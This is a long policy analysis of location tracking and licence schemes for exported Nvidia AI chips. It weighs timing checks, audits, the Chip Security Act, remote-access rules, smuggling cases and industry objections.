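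A missing chip isn't proof of smuggling either, because it may have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. If a register were a year out of date, a sample of 59 chips would have roughly a 23 per cent chance of including at least one that had broken. The owner would need to show what had happened to it.

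At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year in the same study, a fleet of 20,000 chips would have about 90 replacements a year, so 59 return requests would increase the work by about two-thirds. That is more than the small fraction that Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to add to the swaps data centres already make, but it still seems manageable for a company of that size. The burden would be lighter if inspectors checked most of the sample in some other way and asked for only a few chips back.

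### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

These methods all give information about a chip's location, but none of them stops the chip from working. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs makes the same point about Fleet Intelligence, which can show Nvidia that a chip is in a forbidden country but doesn't let the company switch it off.

Disabling a chip would take a separate mechanism. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one called offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence. Brass and Aarne discuss a "region lock" that would shut a chip down if it could not verify its location. A milder version would slow the links between chips, which would hamper training large models but might leave a single server usable.

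The two functions are easy to confuse because politicians have proposed them together. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, wanted rules to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Nvidia objects strongly to the second idea, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

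Mistakes would also do more harm in a system that disables chips than in one that only reports failed checks. If a congested network makes it seem that a chip in Johor could be in China, a reporting system produces a query that the owner can answer with a video call, while a disabling system could needlessly halt a customer's work. The implementation plan allows for the possibility that chips might eventually slow down or switch off after failed checks, but only once engineers have thoroughly tested the system's accuracy and security.

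A disabling system would also have to handle chips that are kept offline, which can neither reply to a landmark nor receive a command. To stop such a chip, Nvidia would have to design it to shut down unless it had recently passed a check. The chip would then need a reliable internal clock, which the owner could not turn back, to measure the time since it last passed.

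## Which diverted chips would tracking catch, and which would it miss?

A tracking system compares where a chip is with where it should be, so it is best at catching chips that are sold to a company in, say, Malaysia and then smuggled to China. It is much less useful against the other ways Chinese organisations get American computing power, because in most of them the chip is in a permitted place or entered China long ago.

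| Source of computing | Would tracking show a problem? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled after tracking begins | Yes, if owners must make them report | The chip replies too slowly from China, or doesn't reply |
| Chips already in China | No | Nobody enrolled them, and their owners have no reason to do so now |
| Chips sold to China under licence | Only in part | China is the permitted place, so the system would have to show which site the chip is at |
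| Chips resold inside China | Rarely | The user changes, but the chip may move only a few kilometres |
| Chips rented in a data centre abroad | No | The chip is where its licence allows |
| Military jobs sent to a commercial data centre in China | No | Only data moves |

Tracking would miss the smuggled chips already in China. This is a large gap, though their share of the country's computing will shrink as newer chips arrive. If they provide a quarter of it now, smuggling stops and the total doubles every year, they will provide about 3 per cent in three years. That decline would matter much less to a military unit than to a company trying to train a leading model, because an H100 that can run a translation model in 2026 should still be able to run it in 2029.

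Licensed chips are hard to track for a different reason. To show which Chinese data centre an H200 is in, a verifier would need landmarks close by. These would probably have to be inside China, where Brass and Aarne warn that the PLA could more easily take them over. If the licensed buyer resold a server to a military laboratory across town, the chip's response delay would hardly change. A move from Shanghai to Beijing might cause a lasting change in the usual delay, which Brass and Aarne suggest treating as a reason to investigate, but a new network connection can have the same effect.

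A tracking requirement that began at export would also miss chips that smugglers buy in the United States and never properly declare, as in Hsu's Houston case. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned firms in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. To cover such chips, tracking would have to start when Nvidia first sells them, wherever the buyer is.

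### The dummy servers

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that conspirators sent servers from Southeast Asia to China and showed inspectors thousands of replicas. If the chips had been required to send signed replies to a landmark server in Singapore, the replicas would have failed because they contained no working chips, and so no secret keys to sign with. Moving serial-number stickers onto them would not have helped. The real chips had keys but could not have replied from China quickly enough to pass. The conspirators would have needed an excuse for why the chips had not passed, perhaps that the servers were still in storage.

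How much smuggling this would have prevented depends on how soon the chips had to report. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers over 2024 and 2025. If it bought them at a steady rate and the first chips had 60 days to report, it would have bought roughly $200 million worth before anyone noticed. But prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. A 60-day deadline would have been too late to stop those shipments, unless chips the company had bought earlier had already missed their deadline.

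Tracking also depends on a list of chips that the people running the scheme can't edit. Two of the accused allegedly used their positions at Super Micro to deceive its compliance department, so they might have left some chips off the list if the company had kept it. Nvidia or BIS could keep a separate list.

Even a late alert would improve on most investigations so far. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025, and prosecutors brought charges in August 2025. Investigators reconstructed the shipments from transport and payment records.

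In another case, agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server company, on 1 October 2026. An indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user papers. Some contained RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards as well as A100s and H100s. A tracking scheme limited to data-centre chips would miss the gaming cards.

### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

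A location check would not flag chips that a data centre in Malaysia rents to a Chinese company. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance used Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s there. If so, a company in Beijing could be using the chips while every one of them responded to a landmark server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, and the system would correctly report that none had moved.

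The project was reportedly worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times as much as all the hardware Aolani had owned before. A careful seller would ask who was paying for such an expansion and find the answer in contracts and bank records. For cases like this, Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors examine how much computing each cloud company provides to its customers. Location checks could still confirm that the chips had stayed in Malaysia.

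Such arrangements generally needed no licence before the remote-access rule of November 2026, and they had become one of the main ways for Chinese companies to use advanced Nvidia hardware, according to TechSpot. The House Select Committee cites a report that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. Chinese developers have also negotiated to rent systems based on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware (*Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*).

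The best-known figures on Chinese renting come from Johor. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*) that ByteDance alone leases about 90 per cent of the state's computing capacity, but S&P Global, cited in The Korea Times, puts all Chinese technology companies' share of data-centre capacity at 65 per cent. Either the two figures measure different things or one of them is wrong.

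Neither figure is a count of AI chips. A source familiar with DayOne, a data-centre operator, told The Straits Times that TikTok accounted for less than 40 per cent of the company's bookings and used its facilities for ordinary processors. Some of the Chinese computing in Johor therefore does not use restricted chips.

The amount of computing China rents worldwide is even less certain. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The true figure can't be near the top of that range if ChinaTalk is right that China has access to between 1.8 and 4.8 million in total, including rented capacity. But even the bottom of the range is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing, 660,000. Tracking would therefore probably miss an amount of rented computing at least as large as the smuggled computing it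 is meant to stop.

The best-documented military rental is inside China, where the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera a contract for GPU time. WireScreen points out that the military can then send jobs to a commercial data centre over the network, with no shipment to stop at the border. If smugglers supplied such a centre after tracking began, the system might show that the chips had disappeared from Malaysia or Thailand, but not that the military was one of the centre's customers.

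### When a chip does not reply

A chip can reply only if it has power, a network connection and an owner who lets the messages through. A smuggler could keep it offline, and a military laboratory might do so anyway to protect its data. For tracking to work, owners therefore have to make their chips report on schedule, and somebody has to pursue any chips that fail to report.

That requires a register of each chip, its owner and where it should be. Brass and Aarne would treat a chip as suspicious if it had never reported or had stopped reporting. They compare location checks to how mobile networks block stolen phones. The comparison overstates tracking's strength, because a smuggled H100 works offline, while a stolen phone is not much use without a network.

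Chips also can't reply while they are in a crate or a warehouse, as Avellar and Grunewald note. A shell company that imports chips usually sends them on to China without installing them, so those chips would never have reported from anywhere. This makes the deadline for a chip's first report the most important one. If it is too short, it will catch honest buyers whose data centres aren't finished, but a long deadline gives the shell company time to disappear. A buyer who needed more time could perhaps show an auditor the boxed servers and switch on a few chosen at random.

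Chips also stop reporting for innocent reasons. They break, their owners sell them, or they are in data centres kept offline for security. The unsigned implementation plan would require owners to report events such as resale and retirement. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, says periodic on-site audits could cover offline data centres.

Frequent checks make it easier to ignore the occasional failure. In the system that Rajaraman and colleagues propose, an honest chip fails about one check in a thousand by chance, and the verifier flags a chip only if it fails at least nine of its last thousand. If failures are independent, the verifier would wrongly flag an honest chip in about one in a million runs of a thousand checks. But a cut cable could make every chip in a data centre fail its checks at once, so investigators would have to rule out an outage before they suspected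 smuggling.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not yet work like this. An operator can remove the software, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to require the software outside the United States for "neoclouds", which are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. The requirement might therefore miss a shell company that poses as an ordinary business buying servers for its own use. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for cloud companies that fail to comply.

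### Cheating

Someone who keeps a smuggled chip online has to make it appear to be somewhere else. They could try to falsify the delays, copy the chip's secret key or take over some of the landmarks.

Slowing a chip's replies is easy but doesn't achieve much. It expands the area where the chip could be to a suspicious size, potentially the whole globe, according to AI Frontiers. Making a distant chip seem close takes much more money and skill. Defenders can make this harder by placing landmarks near approved data centres, registering each chip to a particular site and checking the route its messages take.

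A copied key would be more serious, though keys are hard to extract. Physical checks are a useful second defence. If BIS told the owner to send the chip to an embassy, a copy of the key on another computer would not help the owner pass the check.

Landmarks are ordinary servers, and hackers can break into them. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a computer's apparent position by about 700 km. That could place a chip near a border in the wrong country, but it would not make a chip in Hainan appear to be in Singapore, some 2,000 km away. Having several companies run the landmarks would make it harder for an attacker to control a third of them.

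Rajaraman and colleagues suggest building a 5G radio into the same package as the chip, so that unpredictable network delays leave less room for cheating. They have tested the idea only in simulations. It would need a private 5G cell at every approved site and new hardware in every chip, so it could not help with chips that Nvidia has already sold.

Brass and Aarne accept that a skilled and determined adversary could probably defeat a timing system. They compare it to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through. They expect it to deter companies that are afraid of being caught and to expose some smugglers who make mistakes. That seems reasonable, since the people in the known cases relied mainly on false papers, new labels and apparent shell companies, although China's intelligence services could presumably use better methods.

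### After an alert

An alert would only start an inquiry. BIS or an auditor would ask the owner to explain, then inspect the site by video or in person if the explanation was poor. If the chips were missing, BIS could fine the buyer or put it on the Entity List, sellers could refuse its next order, and the Justice Department could prosecute anyone it could arrest.

Refusing further sales is probably the quickest of these. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after American investigators asked for its sales records. Tom's Hardware reports that the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended its contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer.

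The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed and its affiliates until that November, about two years after the American inquiry began. Malaysia's government then told data-centre operators not to host or serve them, The Straits Times reported. Better location data might have shortened the inquiry, but the case would still have needed investigators, foreign cooperation and a decision to act.

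BIS has few people to follow up the alerts. Avellar and Grunewald write that even the $450 million budget the administration requested for 2027 would not fully solve the problem. If smugglers learned that nobody was following up, they would have little reason to fear the alerts.

The House Select Committee says that criminal violations are extremely hard to prove and that the law tightly limits civil fines. A dated record of missed replies could help prosecutors show that chips never reached the declared data centre. But it would not show that the seller knew, which is often harder to prove.

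Diverted chips would keep working in China even if they were tracked. The main tracking bill in Congress says it must not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Tracking would therefore help mainly by deterring smuggling and by stopping smugglers from buying more chips.

Cutting off one shell company does not achieve much if its owner can set up another. Sellers could make this harder by limiting new customers to small orders until their first chips had reported. With a limit of 500 chips, someone who wanted 10,000 would need 20 shell companies, and investigating any one of them might expose the rest. The limit would not stop someone who wanted only eight chips, since one shell company could buy them all.

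### Eight chips or ten thousand

A military unit that needs eight chips can order a single server from a dealer in China without smuggling anything itself, and the dealer may still have stock from before tracking began. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power is equivalent to more than 80,000 eight-H100 servers, although most of those chips are presumably in use.

Tracking could raise prices by reducing the supply of new chips, but a buyer who needs only one server may be willing to pay the higher price. If not, the buyer could rent a server for far less, as Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school did.

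Faking locations is also easier for a few chips than for thousands. Suppose each chip has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance each year of its false location being detected. Someone with eight chips would have less than a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year, while someone with 10,000 would expect about ten detections and almost certainly face at least one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* likewise argues that tracking would be a particularly strong deterrent for large data centres.

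A laboratory that wants 10,000 chips needs about 1,250 servers, which would cost around $280 million at the price in the Thai smuggling case. It will also need spare parts and, soon, newer chips, so it has much more to lose if its suppliers are cut off. Tracking is most likely to work against buyers like this. But they are mostly commercial companies, and they may be able to rent chips abroad instead. ByteDance's reported project in Malaysia, for example, has more than 30,000 chips.

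The effect on the PLA would therefore be mostly indirect. If tracking stopped a company such as DeepSeek from getting its next few thousand smuggled chips, and the company could not rent or buy enough others, the PLA might have to wait some months longer for a better model. A PLA unit that wanted a single server to run the current model would probably still get one.

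## Who would require tracking, and what are the objections?

Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory for AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to impose it. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker needed to agree to include the Act in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. But Congress had not yet held the final votes, and the negotiators had not published their wording.

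### From May 2025 to the defence bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton, also a Republican, sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it.

The first version of the Act gave Commerce 180 days to require tracking. Huizenga had extended this to a year by late August 2025, when he drafted an amendment to attach the Act to that year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The association may have lobbied in private, but it did not publicly oppose the bill until March 2026, seven months after Huizenga's draft.

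The Act did not become law in 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Prosecutors had charged the three men in the Super Micro case that month.

By mid-July, the Act was set to go into the Senate's defence bill along with two others, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

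Representative Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, said a scandal at Nvidia in November had won it more support among his colleagues, Infobae reported. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports of his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later.

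The White House could still have tried to remove the Act at this stage. In 2025, it backed Nvidia's successful lobbying to remove another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. This time it has signalled support for some of the chip measures, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce*.

### What the Act would require

Huizenga's June 2026 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the details. It was written for the House version of the defence bill. People familiar with the final negotiations told Eastland that the three chip bills had changed only minimally, but individual provisions could still differ from the draft.

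The draft covers advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, if the maker designs or markets them for data centres. It excludes gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, but not while the chip is in the United States.

Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to China or another country of concern. Despite the name, this need not be part of the chip. Commerce could accept any of the following:

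- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed replies to a landmark server
- any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The company statements, which the draft calls "attestations", are separate from a chip's cryptographic proof of identity. An American company making one would have to show that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might demand timed replies from a new cloud company in Malaysia but accept a yearly statement from Microsoft about its data centres in Germany.

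If the president signed the Act at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have this timetable:

| Latest date | What Commerce would do |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| September 2027 | Publish draft regulations |
| December 2027 | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| December 2028 | Finish its first study of stronger mechanisms |
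| December 2030 | Require stronger mechanisms based on that study, if it chooses to |

These are limits, and Commerce could move faster. Rehman thinks it should, and also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced.

Huizenga's June draft is weaker than the version the committee approved in March. The March version directed Commerce to require verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June draft directs it to do so only to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself will make. The March version also required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering. Under the June draft, the rule "may" include that requirement.

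Commerce also "may" keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and may demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain. Without this record, Commerce would find it hard to notice a chip that had never reported. The law allows Commerce to build a strong system, but the department could probably also comply by accepting audits and company statements, without keeping the record or requiring failures to be reported.

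So the Act's effect depends heavily on who runs Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw merit in Huang's argument for keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, according to Mint. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told House investigators on 2 December that Commerce had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, and Teter passed their position on to American officials, according to a committee summary cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The conditions were supposed to constrain these customers, though regulators commonly consult the companies they regulate. It isn't clear whether Commerce changed anything in response to their comments.

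One provision would help with the shortage of evidence about military use. Within 180 days, and every year after that, the Pentagon would have to tell Congress how the PLA's Rocket Force uses AI and exploits access to American and allied chips. Part of the report could be secret. The provision doesn't mention the Cyberspace Force, which sought more American AI technology than any other branch in WireScreen's records.

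### Nvidia's own measures

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government explore location verification for advanced chips, but it placed no duty on chip companies. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Act's sponsors present the bill as a way to carry out this recommendation.

Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026 and said it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and to create a team to test the national security risks of its products and customers, Martin reported. A new chief compliance officer will report to Huang and the board, according to CBS News.

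Nvidia made these promises while under criminal and congressional scrutiny, and it could withdraw them later. The announcement came the day before House members questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours. He conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

At the Senate hearing two days later, Huang said that American companies should get the most advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks asked why, in that case, Nvidia had lobbied so hard against the Gain AI Act, his bill to give American buyers priority. Eastland reports that Huang called the bill "detrimental" to the country when speaking to journalists at the Capitol in 2025, but Huang said at the hearing that he didn't recall the remark. Nvidia's position has evidently changed with the politics, which is a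 good reason to want a legal requirement even if the company means what it says now.

### The rules on overseas data centres

Location checks can't stop Chinese companies from renting chips remotely, because the chips stay where they should be. The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses this gap by requiring data centres to have a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing. To enforce the rule, BIS relies on chip suppliers and data centres to find out who the customers are.

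A supplier must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre withholds the information, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers intermediaries that train models on a Chinese company's behalf. It applies to chips already abroad, so a data centre in Johor that takes on a large Chinese customer next year may need a licence for servers it bought in 2025, as The National Law Review explains.

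The Vanguard USA reports an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. This could matter to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on such a system. An inspector would have to look at the software to tell whether the same chips were also training a language model.

The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate rented computing. Nvidia has asked Congress to give the new rule a firmer legal basis, and the AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access.

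The government was also divided. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticized Commerce for not acting against Megaspeed.

Foreign governments can gather some of the same information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A data centre that reported 10,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 1,000 would attract attention.

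### Who would do the work

BIS would have to process new licences for five countries, check the data centres that already serve Chinese companies and, if the Act passes, design and run a tracking system. Huizenga's June draft authorises no extra money for this, and BIS would probably be short of staff even with the $450 million requested for 2027.

The workload depends on how often chips that haven't been diverted fail their checks. Suppose one in a thousand needs a follow-up each year, and each follow-up takes half a working day. A million chips would then occupy two or three people full time, which BIS could surely manage. If one chip in 20 needed a follow-up, the work would take more than 100 people, not counting site visits.

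Companies worry about delays as well. Richard Rudometkin, a vice-president at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. But he said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. The June draft of the Act is meant to allow a similar bargain. It calls for Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that carry a security mechanism.

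### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the tracking requirements in these words in March 2026. The first two are fair, because nobody has yet run timing checks on hundreds of thousands of chips behind many different companies' firewalls.

The claim that tracking is infeasible is harder to defend. Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster co-sponsors the Act, and this is only his account of a private conversation. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that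 it would require customers to use software to verify their chips' location, so he was probably right that the company thought tracking was feasible.

The objection is also weaker against the Act than against timing checks. Commerce could require only techniques that were feasible when the Act became law, and the June draft doesn't direct it to require hardware changes. If timing checks turned out badly, the department could use audits instead, though they would cost more.

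Nvidia has also suggested that tracking would be a lot of trouble for a small problem. According to Infobae, the company said in early October that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's tally of known cases.

### A new way in for hackers

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia was preparing to sell to China again. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 had any. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. According to Export Compliance Daily, the company said "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" because hackers could use one too.

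That is a strong argument against a secret way to control a chip, but a location check does not have to be secret or control the chip. In the timing method, the chip only has to sign a number, not accept commands or reveal what it is working on. The software can also be public, as the code of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent already is.

Some risk remains, because any software that answers messages from outside can have flaws, and chips that normally have no internet connection would need one. A mistake in a firmware update sent to every chip could affect many data centres at once. Operators could reduce the risk by passing the messages through a separate, tightly restricted computer, though this might slow the replies. For very sensitive sites, an audit would be safer.

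The June draft doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a feature that stops a chip working outside a permitted area, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. But it doesn't ban such features either, because it leaves the department's other powers intact. Foreign buyers, whether in China or France, might therefore not find the draft very reassuring.

China's government has political reasons to object, regardless of the technical risk. When the three chip bills moved towards inclusion in the defence bill in July 2026, its embassy in Washington accused the United States of disrupting global supply chains, according to Chow. That complaint applies much more to the two bills that restrict sales than to the one that checks where chips go.

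### Losing customers to Huawei

In an opinion article that otherwise criticizes Nvidia, The Business Times calls Huang's claim that bans strengthen Chinese chipmakers the company's strongest remaining argument. But it is an argument against banning sales. Tracking would affect foreign sales only if customers disliked it enough to buy other chips.

The direct cost of tracking, about $12.50 a chip at the highest estimate, is unlikely to drive buyers away. Distrust could have more effect, because a government that doesn't want Washington to know where its chips are might prefer a slower chip from Huawei.

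Huawei has few chips to sell abroad for now, because it can't meet demand inside China, but the objection will become more serious as its production grows. In China, Nvidia has little left to lose from tracking. It has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland.

The Act allows for that possibility. Commerce would have to assess every year how competitive foreign chips had become, and could waive the tracking requirements with 30 days' notice to Congress. To do so, it would have to find that tracking unduly burdened American competitiveness and was inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers hadn't dealt with the problem of untracked foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions would make the waiver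 difficult to use if Commerce took them seriously.

### Customers' data

How much a customer would reveal depends on the tracking method. A timing check discloses that a particular chip exists and roughly how far it is from a few servers. That reveals very little about a large data centre, because its location is seldom a secret.

Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including readings on power use and workload, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. Someone with several months of those readings might work out when a customer was training a large model and how quickly the customer was expanding. A cloud company could reasonably object to giving its supplier that information, especially if the supplier also invests in the cloud company's competitors. Nvidia could meet the objection by offering a version that checked only identity and location.

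The register that Commerce may keep would be even more sensitive, because it would list the location and user of each chip. It would be a great help to investigators, and just as useful to a spy who stole it. BIS could limit the damage from a theft by recording only a country and a reference number for each chip, and leaving the exact address with the seller until an investigator needed it.

Some countries also restrict what data companies may send abroad. The June draft tells Commerce to explain how its regulations would apply in those countries and to be flexible where local law requires it. Smugglers might then prefer to work through countries with exemptions, unless Commerce required audits instead of data.

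### Who stands to gain

Nvidia has an obvious interest in avoiding restrictions, but some supporters of tracking also have money at stake. Intel, a competitor of Nvidia's, offers a service that confirms the identity of Nvidia's chips, and a legal requirement could bring it customers. WireScreen, whose study of PLA purchases strengthened the case for tighter enforcement, sells data on Chinese companies to people who need to screen them. American cloud companies could also gain if Commerce accepted written statements from them but required their foreign competitors to install software or admit inspectors.

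In June 2026, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cited an allegation by Culper Research, a short-seller, that China still accounted for more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue through smuggling and South-East Asian intermediaries. Culper profits when the shares it bets against fall. These interests don't make the sources' evidence wrong. WireScreen's records, for example, list real tenders, and other researchers have found similar ones. Culper's percentage deserves more caution, because an outsider can't easily trace Nvidia's sales to their final users.

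### Foster's licence to operate

The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but not stop it working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, Infobae reports.

Unlike tracking, a scheme like this could affect even a smuggled server kept offline, which would stop working when its licence ran out unless its owner bypassed the lock. But the scheme would work only on chips built or updated to require a licence, so the H100s already in China would keep working.

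The security objection is much stronger for licence checks. A licence check that fails by mistake stops the owner's computers, whereas after a mistaken location failure the chip keeps running and the owner gets an email. Suppose every chip held a 30-day licence and renewed it only on the last day. If the licensing service broke down for a week, nearly a quarter of the chips would shut down, possibly including some that hospitals or banks relied on. Renewing the 30-day licences weekly would avoid this, since each chip would have at least 23 days left when the breakdown began.

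Early renewal wouldn't protect against an attack on the licensing system. An attacker who stole the signing key could issue licences to smuggled chips, and one who took over the renewal service could refuse them to everyone else. The American government could also refuse licences to a country it had fallen out with. Foreign buyers would have to trust it not to, which gives them a much stronger reason to consider Huawei than a location check does.
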